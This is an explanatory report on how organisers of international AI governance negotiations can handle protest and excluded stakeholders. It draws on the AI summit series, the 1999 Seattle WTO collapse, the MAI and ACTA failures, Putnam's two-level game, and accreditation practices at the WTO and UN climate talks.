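# Handling public protest and excluded stakeholders in international AI governance summits

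## AI summits, who is left out of them, and who protests

International AI governance is the attempt by governments to agree on how companies and states may build and use artificial intelligence. It happens mostly at summits of leaders and ministers, at United Nations conferences, and in private talks between the presidents of the United States and China. No world AI agency exists, and very little of what governments have agreed so far is binding. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) finds the response fragmented and unevenly representative. He adds that a small number of companies still make many of the important decisions about what to build, how quickly, and with what safeguards.

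Many of the people who will live with the results of AI summits have no part in them, and some have begun to demonstrate. Organisers who want to show that they listened usually point to *civil society*, meaning organised groups that are neither governments nor companies, such as charities, trade unions and campaign groups. *Affected groups* are the people who bear the consequences of a decision, whether or not an organisation speaks for them. A translator who has lost her work to a language model and belongs to no union is affected, but she may have nobody to speak for her even at a summit that many charities attend. *Excluded stakeholders* are affected groups and governments that have no real part in a decision that concerns them. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a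 hundred other countries had joined none.

### The summit series

The best-known meetings are those in the AI summit series, which began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The series has no charter or permanent secretariat. Each host chooses the theme, the guests and the name, so one host's promise about openness does not bind the next.

| Meeting | Host and date | Attendance | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
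| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023 | About 100 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, which 28 countries (China and the US among them) and the EU endorsed |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and the United Kingdom, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders by video link, ministers in person | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by 16 companies |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India as co-chair, 10–11 February 2025 | Over 1,000 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and the UK did not sign |
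| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India, 16–20 February 2026 | 600,000 recorded | New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, voluntary pledges by companies |
| Geneva | Switzerland, 21–22 June 2027 | | |

The attendance figures come from a Brookings Institution commentary, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026), and they do not measure the same thing. Bletchley was a closed meeting. New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and it ran for five days alongside an exhibition. NewsDrum's *Congress Protest India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists more than 20 heads of state, over 60 ministers and about 500 prominent people from the AI world at New Delhi. The part of the summit where governments and companies dealt with each other was therefore nearer in size to Paris than the headline number suggests. Critics of both Bletchley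 and New Delhi complained about who got into the discussions that mattered, and admitting 600,000 people to New Delhi did not address that complaint.

The summits' focus has also shifted. Chesterman notes that Paris replaced "safety" with "action" in the title, and that many attendees described it as a trade show. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as continuing this trend, showcasing national AI champions and giving governance less attention. People who wanted to discuss ethics or safety increasingly did so at side events, such as AI Safety Connect and the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium. An organisation can spend the whole week at such events without contributing to the summit's text.

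Geneva will host the next summit, and Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) gives the dates. The call by the minister, Albert Rösti, sets a standard by which others can judge his government. Alanoca and Okolo point to two things that make this standard harder to meet in Geneva, which are visas and the cost of staying in one of the most expensive places in the world.

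### The other places where governments talk about AI

The United Nations has its own meeting, the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance, which the General Assembly set up by consensus. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and meets again in New York in May 2027. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), it is the first forum with a General Assembly mandate in which all governments, along with other participants, can discuss AI rules together. It includes more governments than any rival forum, but their common purpose is much weaker. The EU, Australia and Uruguay spoke of AI grounded in human rights law, whereas the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The recurring theme was access to the technology. Broader participation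 may therefore not produce stricter safety rules, because many of the governments that smaller forums leave out have a different first concern.

Smaller groups reach agreement faster, but their agreements cover less. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join.

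Ten days later the leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes the US and China, finished their summit in Shenzhen. Observers expected China, which held the chair, to push for AI regulation, but it got little. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) describes a four-year roadmap that includes AI governance, within a framework that remains voluntary and non-binding. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) is more sober and specific, reporting that on AI the leaders merely praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its AI initiative.

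That initiative, which runs from 2026 to 2030, opens with APEC's hopes for innovation, productivity and growth. The leaders also endorsed a separate statement on using AI and other new technologies for employment, as Profile's *Декларация саммита АТЭС не упоминает украинский конфликт и ситуацию вокруг Ирана* (2026) reports, and asked governments to keep data leaks, online fraud and illegal uses of AI in mind. In an earlier statement, issued after a forum on AI in July, APEC (2026) listed secure development among four areas for cooperation. None of these accounts mentions limits on the most capable systems or tests for them.

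The talks that bear most directly on such limits are between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel between their governments on AI safety. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two men had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and to keep AI from acting autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese version, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for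 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is softer. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. That falls short of a rule about weapons, and outsiders can only guess which version is closer to what the two men agreed.

US officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI of every sort, and the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to the term. This usage is easily confused with that of protesters who demand a ban on superintelligence, by which they mean a future AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities.

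### Declarations and obligations

Almost everything described so far is a declaration or a voluntary pledge. A government that signs a declaration announces an intention, and no parliament has to approve it. A government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, without stopping others from signing.

A negotiation that produces obligations works differently. Delegates bargain over a draft clause by clause, often under a rule that everyone must consent. Governments then sign the treaty, but it becomes binding on a country only after ratification, a domestic approval that often requires a vote in parliament months or years later.

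Protest and exclusion therefore do different damage at a summit and in a treaty negotiation. Officials have usually settled most of a summit declaration before the leaders arrive, so a crowd that blocks the road delays speeches and embarrasses the host. A group shut out of the summit loses influence over the agenda and the chance to challenge claims made there. Alanoca and Okolo give the example of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who in New Delhi played down AI's energy use by remarking that training a human also takes a lot of energy. In a treaty negotiation, both sides have more to lose. A government that had no say in the draft can withhold its consent, and an excluded campaign group can take its case to the parliament that has to ratify the treaty. The negotiators may also have real secrets to protect.

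So lessons from a summit that produces a declaration apply poorly to *AI safety negotiations*, meaning talks between governments, sometimes with companies, on limits, tests or safeguards for the most capable systems. Those talks will have to produce obligations if they are to constrain anyone.

Trade diplomats distinguish between a negotiation's *external transparency*, which is its openness to the public, and its *internal transparency*, which is its openness to member governments that are not in the room. A host can provide one without the other. It can stream every speech while five delegations write the text in private, or send each draft to all governments and publish nothing. The Trump–Xi talks are largely closed to both groups, so other governments and the public learn what happened from the same press briefing.

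### Who protests, and what they ask for

Some AI protesters fear what advanced AI could do to humanity. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants to halt development of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Stop the AI Race, led from San Francisco by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, began with a narrower demand. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), the group's only demand in July 2026 was that the head of every major AI company commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same.

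In about eight months, the group's target moved from company executives to heads of state. By September it also wanted a global treaty to limit what advanced AI can do, as Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported. By November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, it was calling for a treaty between the US and China that would prohibit superintelligence, according to TVN's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, had already published a proposed agreement in May, modelled on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons.

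Other protesters object to what AI is already doing. Pull the Plug, a British group, cites misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work and environmental damage. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* says governments and technology companies should not be the only ones making decisions about AI. The group wants citizens' assemblies (panels of ordinary people) with legal force. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded Irreplaceable in August 2026 to press Congress for legislation.

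The fight over data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, involves different political groups. Dawn's *Data centre protests held across US as backlash grows* describes HumansFirst, whose co-founder Amy Kremer once led part of the conservative Tea Party movement. She and some fellow organisers reject moratoriums. They want an open approval process, protection for water and other resources, well-paid union jobs, and some way to hold developers to their promises. They also object that some local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers. No summit caused this complaint about secrecy, and a treaty on superintelligence would not address a Californian's fears for the Colorado River.

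The two camps overlap. They marched together in London in February 2026, and Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reports that PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd that they agreed only on slowing down.

The protests have drawn small crowds. In London, a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen people. The joint march in February 2026 had about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. Counts differ for PauseAI's march to Downing Street on 21 November. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak reported hundreds, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) reported hundreds at Pull the Plug's own march on 5 December.

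Stop the AI Race's protests in San Francisco have not grown in the same way. They drew nearly 200 people in March 2026 (Trazzi's own count), about 400 on 11 July, dozens on Thursday 17 September and about 150 on Saturday 14 November. The protests did spread to other cities, however. On 14 November the group held rallies in some 20 cities, including Montreal, Berlin and Paris, where about 100 people marched.

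Protests elsewhere have also tended to be widespread but small. Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October reached 50 American cities and campuses, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. Opponents of data centres rallied in at least 125 places across the United States on 18 July, though Dawn gives no crowd sizes. *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (Hale, 2026) reported a European counterpart in November.

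AI protests have so far drawn hundreds of people to any one place, or about a thousand by the highest estimate. Evidence of how tens of thousands of demonstrators affect a negotiation therefore has to come from other subjects, mainly trade and climate. It would still be rash to plan for Geneva on the assumption that a few hundred will turn up, because far more people share the protesters' grievance than have marched about it. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Dawn, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of data centre construction, and 14% would support a data centre for AI in their own community.

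The media attention around a summit can also attract protest that has little to do with its subject. On the last day of the New Delhi summit, about ten members of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, got into the venue. Some were shirtless, and they chanted against Prime Minister Narendra Modi for a few minutes until security staff removed them. The Hans India's *Youth Congress members stage shirtless protest at AI Summit, detained* (2026) lists their complaints as unemployment, inflation and a trade deal with the United States. They also accused the government of putting corporate interests first.

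For an organiser, what protesters want from a meeting matters more than their numbers. Stop the AI Race wants Trump and Xi to meet and sign an agreement, so a blockade that wrecked the talks would hurt its own cause. Pull the Plug wants regulation but distrusts the people who would write it, so a real say in the decision might win over some of its members. The people who marched against the G7 in June 2026 opposed the forum itself, so better wording in a communiqué would not address their objection.

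## How protest and exclusion stop an agreement

A noisy opponent may have no means of stopping a negotiation, while a government that could stop it may keep quiet until the last day. An organiser's first task is therefore to work out which opponents can actually block this agreement. They have four main routes:

- Demonstrators keep delegates out of the room until too little time remains.
- Governments that had no part in the drafting refuse to join a consensus.
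- A government that the others cannot do without pulls out under pressure at home.
- Governments sign, but a parliament refuses ratification.

Each way of stopping an agreement calls for a different remedy. More police can reopen a blocked street but cannot win over a parliament, and inviting campaigners into the hall does not help a delegation that hasn't seen the draft. In Seattle in 1999, protesters blockaded the WTO talks and excluded governments revolted in the same week, and people still disagree about whether either caused the talks to collapse.

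### Seattle, 1999

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes international trade rules, largely by consensus. In 1999 it had 135 members, about four-fifths of them developing countries. Their trade ministers met in Seattle from 30 November to 3 December to launch a new round of negotiations. For the most part, they had to agree only on what to negotiate, not on new rules.

Preparations had gone badly. Westin (2000), in *World Trade Organization*, told the US Senate what Congress's auditors had found after talking to officials from 14 countries. The draft declaration ran to 32 pages and had nearly 400 items in brackets, which mark disputed wording. A quarrel over the next director-general had left the WTO without a leader for five of the 11 months available to prepare. Rockwell (2024), a retired chief spokesman of the WTO, writes in his Wilson Center article *Seattle Debacle Presaged the End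 of the Road for Open Trade* that members had put forward 802 proposals since August 1998 and approved none of them.

On the first morning of the WTO conference in Seattle, several hundred activists occupied important intersections around the convention centre. Marches, including a very large one by trade unions, then brought the crowd to about 40,000, though *From Seattle and Doha to Cancun* (Moon, 2003) gives a peak of 45,000 and *The WTO* (Sinclair, 2000) more than 50,000. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative who was supposed to chair the conference, could not get in. The organisers cancelled the opening ceremony, and the mayor declared a civil emergency (Seattle Municipal Archives, *World Trade Organization Protests in Seattle*). A few hundred people, about as many as the larger AI protests have drawn, were enough to start closing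 the streets, but the tens of thousands who followed made it far harder for the police to reopen them.

Foreign officials most often told Westin's team that they had lost one or two days of work at the four-day conference because of the protests. Some added that they could not move safely around the city, so they missed the informal conversations in which delegates normally settle their differences.

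Inside, Barshefsky and the new director-general, Mike Moore, first tried to include everyone by setting up five working groups, open to all members, to turn the draft into an agreed text. But governments could only take part in a group if they had someone to send. According to IATP, an American institute that follows farm and trade policy, Japan had 88 negotiators in Seattle and the United States had 85, while Dominica could afford four, too few to put one in each group.

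Disputes over farming and labour standards did the most damage. The United States and other big exporters wanted a commitment to abolish farm export subsidies, and the European Union, by far the largest user of them, would not accept that as a starting point. On labour standards, the US wanted a WTO working group, and the EU proposed a joint forum with the International Labour Organization, as Eurofound reported. Developing countries opposed both, suspecting that rich countries would use labour standards as an excuse to keep out goods made by lower-paid workers. President Clinton then told a Seattle newspaper that he would ultimately favour sanctions against countries that broke such standards. PBS NewsHour's *Delegates Reflect After WTO Talks Break Down* (1999) reported that the talks bogged down after this remark, and that India said it would reject even study groups on labour.

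When the working groups could not agree, Barshefsky turned to the *Green Room*, the WTO's name for a small invited meeting in which a few governments prepare a deal for all. Westin says it usually has 20 to 30 members and began on Friday morning, the last day. Khor directed the Third World Network, a group of campaigning organisations from developing countries. His *Seattle Debacle* describes several such meetings, some running at once, with only ten or twenty countries in each. He says most developing countries' ministers were left in the corridors and the canteen, not knowing which meetings were taking place. An Egyptian negotiator, Munir Zahran, told Reuters that the richer countries were "treating us like animals, keeping us out in the cold and telling us nothing". African ministers declared that under the circumstances "we will not be able to join the consensus". Caribbean ministers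 and some Latin American countries issued similar statements.

Clinton had told the ministers that there would be fewer demonstrations once the WTO let in people who represented the protesters outside. He may well have been right, but he was offering external transparency to people who could not veto an agreement. The delegations with a veto were complaining about internal transparency, meaning their own access to the negotiations.

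The Friday Green Room meeting discussed agriculture until mid-afternoon. That afternoon, according to Sinclair, the EU delegation announced that it would move no further on farming until the rest of the declaration was close to agreement. According to a WTO briefing note on the last day, the conference had simply run out of time. Barshefsky suspended it without a declaration or an agreed plan for resuming, and the members did not launch a round until the Doha meeting two years later.

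### Who or what sank the Seattle talks?

Many of the protesters believe that they stopped the agreement. In *Our World Is Not for Sale*, Solnit quotes the organisers' history, in which they say that the blockade prevented all meetings from dawn till dusk on the first day and that the talks collapsed after five days of resistance. This sequence does not by itself show that the protests caused the collapse. Deborah James, a campaigner Solnit interviews, gives much of the credit to the developing countries.

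The protesters have a stronger claim to have stopped the agreement than officials usually allow. Westin concludes that the protests were not a major cause of the failure, yet some of the officials her team interviewed thought that one more day would have been enough. If they were right, the blockade was decisive, because the conference lost at least a day to it. According to one official, the police and the convention centre also refused to let the meeting run past midnight on Friday. Other officials told Westin that no amount of time would have produced a deal, and the state of the text supports their view. By mid-afternoon on the last day, the Green Room had made some progress on agriculture, but labour standards, the complaints about existing agreements and the American rules against *dumping* (selling exports below the home price) were still in dispute.

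Khor thinks the more basic cause was the exclusion of developing countries and their refusal to accept it. Under a consensus rule, their refusal would have stopped a declaration, but nobody put one to them, so they never had to carry out the threat. Sinclair doubts they could have held out for long against a deal between the rich countries and a few large developing ones. Brazil, South Africa, Egypt and India also disliked the process but did not threaten to block consensus over it.

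Most later accounts blame the WTO members' own divisions. Rockwell argues that these guaranteed failure before anyone arrived. Bayne (2000), in *Why Did Seattle Fail?*, compares disruption by campaign groups, the WTO's weak organisation and the errors of governments, and finds governments most to blame. The WTO's *The Seattle Ministerial Conference, 1999* (2005) attributes the failure to poor preparation in Geneva. Some of these writers had reason to play down the protests, and Rockwell had worked for the WTO, which the crowd was denouncing. Sinclair had no such reason, since he thought the demonstrations a success, but he still says the most important cause was that the big trading powers, above all the EU and the US, could not settle their differences.

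The WTO's previous ministerial conference, in Geneva in 1998, also offers a rough comparison. Violent rioting shut down the diplomatic quarter. Ministers had far less to settle there, and they still agreed to start preparing an agenda.

The members' divisions were probably enough to make the Seattle talks fail. The blockade used up time that the ministers could not spare, and anger over the Green Room made it much riskier to push a thin text through on the last night. For an organiser whose draft still has 400 disputed items, the draft is a more urgent problem than the protests.

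Sinclair qualifies this verdict, arguing that governments were so stubborn partly because campaigners had already changed opinion at home. During the conference, the EU's trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, agreed to a working group on biotechnology, which the US and Canada wanted. European environment ministers rebuked him, then most of the trade ministers did, and the concession failed. Years of campaigning about food safety had left him little room to bargain, regardless of the protests at the conference.

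### Two agreements that failed at home

The Multilateral Agreement on Investment would have limited governments' freedom to restrict foreign investors. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began negotiating it in 1995 and expected to finish in two years. In 1997 campaign groups got hold of a draft and posted it online. Opposition spread from country to country, and commentators and members of parliament joined it.

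The negotiators had other problems as well. Henderson (1999), in *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment*, finds that the original aims were too ambitious and that governments did not want to limit their own freedom to act. As the negotiators weakened the draft, its supporters in business and government lost interest. SUNS (1998) reported that by February 1998 the US had withdrawn its support for the existing draft because it considered the text too weak. Campaigners were attacking the same draft for giving companies too much. In April, according to their statement (reproduced by Vallianatos, 1998), the ministers paused the talks until October to consult one another and interested parts of their societies.

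France left before the talks could restart. After a government-appointed commission of inquiry reported, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin told the National Assembly that France would take no further part. According to European Sources Online, he wanted to start again at the WTO, where developing countries would have a seat. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1998), a British minister dated the French announcement to 14 October and said the signing planned for May 1999 was most unlikely. By early December the OECD had confirmed that negotiations were over.

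Henderson, a former head of the OECD's economics department, disliked the campaign against the agreement and thought its arguments exaggerated and often deluded. His account is useful because he still treats the campaign as one of two connected reasons for the failure, alongside the governments' own disagreements. Neumayer (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, names the same two. Henderson also insists that the governments never hid the decision to negotiate. That may be true, but it helped them little because political leaders had barely noticed the talks in the early stages, and few were ready to defend the agreement when the opposition arrived.

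The EU, the US, Japan and eight other countries finished negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement in 2010, to set common standards for enforcing copyright, patents and trademarks. The EU and 22 of its member states signed it in January 2012. Demonstrations began in Poland that month and spread across Europe in February, mostly over fears that the treaty would lead to internet surveillance and censorship. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. The treaty needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

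Two details of that defeat matter to anyone drafting an AI treaty. First, the European Parliament gained its veto over trade agreements only in December 2009, well after the negotiations had begun, so the negotiators came to need an approval they had not needed at the start. Second, the Parliament could accept or reject the text but not amend it, so members who objected to a few passages about the internet could not remove them and keep the rest.

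### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, a 1988 article by the political scientist Robert Putnam, gives the standard account of how domestic politics limits a negotiation. Putnam says negotiators bargain at two levels at once. They try to agree with each other, while each also has to satisfy the people at home who can accept or reject the result. He counts any such approval as ratification, whether a formal vote in parliament or the informal consent of an army, a trade union or an industry.

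Each country has a set of agreements that would win the approval it needs, which Putnam calls its *win-set*. A deal can last only if it is in the win-set of every country whose participation is necessary. If the win-sets do not overlap, negotiators cannot reach such a deal, however skilled or well-intentioned they are. If they misjudge the win-sets, they may sign an agreement that one of them cannot deliver, as the EU did with the anti-counterfeiting treaty. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*.

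A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could be approved at home, is also a bargaining advantage. A negotiator who can credibly say that parliament will reject anything weaker may get better terms. Governments therefore have a reason to exaggerate domestic opposition, and sometimes to welcome a demonstration, though the tactic fails if too many of them use it.

Clinton aimed his remark about sanctions at American unions. It may have made the trade round proposed at Seattle easier to sell to them, but it also made the round harder to sell in India. Sinclair suspects that Clinton may have meant to provoke a refusal so that he could tell the unions he had tried. Clinton also lacked *fast-track* authority, under which Congress votes on a trade agreement as a whole without amending it. Other governments therefore had little reason to make painful concessions for a deal that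 Congress could later amend.

Putnam's model deals less well with exclusion. The African ministers objected to how others had treated them as well as to the contents of a draft, and better wording would not have resolved their complaint about treatment. A government may reject terms it could otherwise have accepted because it took no part in writing them.

### An invented example with three governments

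Suppose three countries are negotiating one clause of an AI safety treaty. The clause would require companies to give international inspectors access to each new frontier model for a set number of days before release. Country A has the largest AI companies and wants a short period. Country B has smaller companies. Country C has none, and wants a long period because its people will use the models but have no control over them. The treaty needs all three countries to agree.

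| Situation | A's legislature accepts | B's accepts | C's accepts | All three accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any protest | 0–45 days | 20–90 | 30–120 | 30–45 |
| Protest in C for stricter testing | 0–45 | 20–90 | 50–120 | Nothing |
| Protest in A for stricter testing | 0–75 | 20–90 | 30–120 | 30–75 |
| Protest in both for stricter testing | 0–75 | 20–90 | 50–120 | 50–75 |
| Protest in A against foreign inspectors | 0–25 | 20–90 | 30–120 | Nothing |

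Public demand for stricter testing destroys the deal if it arises only in country C, whose legislature already wanted more testing than country A's would accept. If it arises in A, it widens the range of possible deals, because legislators there begin to fear voters more than they fear the companies. If people protest in both countries, the treaty survives with at least 50 days of testing, more than anyone could have obtained before the protests. The outcome depends on which legislature changes its position and in which direction, not on the size of the crowds.

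Exclusion can stop an agreement even when the excluded party would have accepted its terms. Suppose A and B settle on 40 days between themselves and hand C the text on the last evening. C's legislature would have accepted 40 days, but its delegates refuse to sign a text they had no part in. A and B could go ahead without C and choose anything from 20 to 45 days, but only if the treaty works without C. It would not work if companies could move their training to C to escape the inspectors. If A and B had invited C earlier, they might have offered it places on the inspection team, and C's legislature might then have settled for 20 days instead of 30.

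Real negotiators do not have such a table. Legislators often do not know what they will accept until a vote is close, and a treaty has many clauses that governments can trade against each other. An organiser could still use rough guesses to see where the range of acceptable terms is narrow and whose refusal would leave no possible agreement.

### Questions to ask before the meeting

- Whose consent does the text need, and would one refusal cost a single signature or the whole agreement?
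- Which of those governments have not yet seen the draft, or have too few delegates to follow the meetings where it will change?
- Is there a participant whose departure would make the agreement pointless? For a limit on the most capable AI systems, the United States and China are the obvious ones.
- Who has to approve the result at home, by what majority, and has anyone asked them what they would reject? A formal treaty needs two-thirds of the US Senate.
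- In which country do the protesters vote, and would meeting their demand bring that country's position closer to the others or push it further away?
- How many points are still in dispute, and could the delegates settle them if they lost a full day?

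## Deciding who takes part and with what rights

A government that can block an agreement usually gets a seat eventually, because the others need its consent. Most affected groups cannot block one, so they take part only if an organiser lets them. The organiser must also decide what they may do there, which often matters more than the decision whether to admit them.

Non-government organisations usually get permission to attend an official meeting through a procedure called *accreditation*. An accredited organisation is normally an *observer*, which means it can attend and sometimes speak, but not vote.

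### Finding who is missing

Waiting for applications is a poor way to find excluded stakeholders, because the people who apply have already heard of the meeting and can afford to go. The UN climate talks have had an open application procedure for decades. According to UNFCCC's *Arrangements for intergovernmental meetings* (2026), a paper by the talks' secretariat, 4,081 organisations had observer status by the end of 2025 and about 1,250 more were waiting for an assessment. Yet 61% of the organisations accredited for the 2025 climate conference had their headquarters in the "Western European and other" group of countries, which includes North America and Australia, while 11% had theirs in Africa.

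To work out who should take part, organisers can start with the draft text. For each clause, they can list who would have to change what they do, who would pay, and who would be hurt if the clause failed, then compare that list with the registrations. They can also check who tried to come but couldn't because of a rejected application, a refused visa or a lack of money. Groups already taking part can suggest others, though they tend to suggest groups they are close to. Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommends holding consultations at events where people already gather, such as the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa.

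This search will turn up more people than any meeting can hold. Four tests help to choose among them:

- How strongly would the decision affect them, and could anyone undo the harm later?
- What do they know that the delegates do not?
- Does somebody in the room already speak for them, and would they agree that this person does?
- Could they block the agreement, or stop it from working?

The tests often give different answers. Take the invented treaty clause from the previous section, which would give international inspectors access to new AI models before release. These are rough guesses at how five candidates would score:

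| Candidate | Affected | Knowledge | Already represented | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI company | Strongly, through cost and delay | Very high | Yes, by lobbyists and often by its home government | Often, through its legislature |
| Independent testing laboratory | Slightly | High | Rarely | No |
| Contract workers who check models for disturbing output | Strongly | High, on working conditions and missed failures | No | No |
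| National trade union federation | Moderately | Some | Partly | Sometimes, through parliament |
| Small country whose public services run on the models | Strongly | Some | No | Only under a consensus rule |

An organiser who selects participants only by blocking power will invite the company and leave out the contract workers, which is roughly what protesters already accuse summits of doing. Rewarding blocking power is also dangerous because it gives other groups a reason to acquire it. Selecting only by harm would leave out the laboratory, and the delegates would have no independent advice on whether the tests were feasible.

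Combining the four scores into one ranking is a mistake because they justify different rights. People with knowledge need a chance to submit evidence and answer questions about it. Those who are badly affected and have no one to speak for them need a speaking slot, and probably travel funding. Anyone who can block the result should see the draft early.

### Five levels of participation

Existing forums offer rights that range from a visitor's badge to a vote.

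| Right | Where groups have had it | Main cost | Who resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend and hear briefings | WTO conferences | Staff time and meeting rooms | Few governments, as long as it stops there |
| Submit written arguments | WTO disputes | Someone has to read and answer them | Many developing countries |
| Speak through self-organised groups | UN climate talks, Committee on World Food Security | Time in meetings, and coordination within each group | Governments that want to keep control of the debate |
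| Sit with the negotiators | Landmine talks in Oslo, 1997 | Secrets are harder to keep | Governments with secrets |
| Vote | International Labour Organization | Governments lose sole control of the text | Nearly all governments elsewhere |

### Badges and briefs at the WTO

The WTO's members adopted guidelines on non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on 18 July 1996 (WTO, *For NGOs*). They told the secretariat to hold symposia, answer requests for briefings and put more documents online. They also recorded a "broadly held view that it would not be possible" for NGOs to take a direct part in the WTO's work, and advised NGOs to talk to their own governments instead. Raghavan (1996), in *WTO 'Guidelines' on Relations with NGOs*, took this to mean that outsiders would hear about decisions after governments had made them.

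In *WTO rules and practices for transparency and engagement with civil society organizations*, WTO official Perez-Esteve (2012) writes that an organisation that wants to attend a ministerial conference has to show that its work relates to the WTO's. The secretariat puts it on a provisional list and circulates the list to members. A badge gives access to the opening and closing sessions and to an NGO Centre, which has meeting rooms and, since 1998, daily briefings. Between conferences, the secretariat held 186 briefings for NGOs from 2000 to 2011. About 350 NGO representatives registered each year for the Public Forum, where they can run their own sessions.

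These rights required few concessions from governments, and some of them achieved little. Few governments attended the early symposia, and NGOs complained that the discussions were useless without them. In 2003 a director-general set up an advisory group of NGOs he had personally invited. It met twice, amid complaints about how he had chosen its members.

NGOs had more success by working with particular governments. Perez-Esteve credits WWF and Oceana with helping to get fishing subsidies onto the agenda, and says Médecins Sans Frontières played a key part in changing the patent rules to help poor countries obtain medicines. Some governments included NGO experts in their delegations. A visitor's badge is therefore much more useful to an organisation that already has specialist staff and a friendly government than to a group with neither.

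An organiser can also take such rights back. Goh (2026), in *Silenced in Yaoundé*, reports that the WTO secretariat banned banners and even silent signs inside the venue the night before the organisation's March 2026 conference in Cameroon. Campaigners said the secretariat had promised them the opposite, and that they had paid for travel and printing relying on that promise. Goh, who writes for the Third World Network, one of the groups affected, also notes that accredited NGOs still cannot observe WTO negotiations, though they can observe the climate talks.

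Written submissions are a possible next step, but they proved contentious in World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes, where they take the form of *amicus curiae* briefs, arguments from someone who is not a party to the case. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals in these disputes, decided that it had the authority to accept such briefs. In November 2000, during a case about asbestos, it published a procedure for outsiders to apply to submit them. Many developing countries objected that the judges were inventing rules, and the chairman of the members' General Council told the judges to exercise "extreme caution". The Appellate Body rejected all seventeen applicants, six because they had missed the deadline and eleven without giving reasons.

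The governments complained, reasonably, that a well-funded campaign group might have been heard in a case where a member government not taking part would not. But a procedure that invites submissions and then rejects them all without explanation is probably worse than no procedure. Anyone who asks for written views on an AI treaty should say beforehand who will read them, how long they may be and when contributors will get an answer. The Global Network Initiative asks for published summaries that explain how submissions influenced the outcome.

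### Speaking through organised groups

Most observers at the climate talks belong to one of nine self-organised *constituencies*: environmental groups, business, trade unions, farmers, Indigenous peoples, local governments, researchers, women's groups and young people. The secretariat allocates each constituency one seat in negotiation meetings, which on average is one seat for more than 400 admitted organisations.

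The arrangement has allowed observers to keep attending, and they made 136 statements in plenary meetings during 2024 and 2025, but the sessions have become very crowded. The mid-year sessions, where officials do much of the preparatory work, have a quota of 2,000 observers. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of observer organisations registered there rose from 377 to 839, while the number of people rose only from 1,400 to 2,330, so the average delegation shrank from 3.7 people to 2.8. By 2025, organisations were nominating five people for every one admitted. UNFCCC warns that if 2,000 organisations ask to attend, each will get at most one place, and concedes that chances to contribute have not kept pace with attendance.

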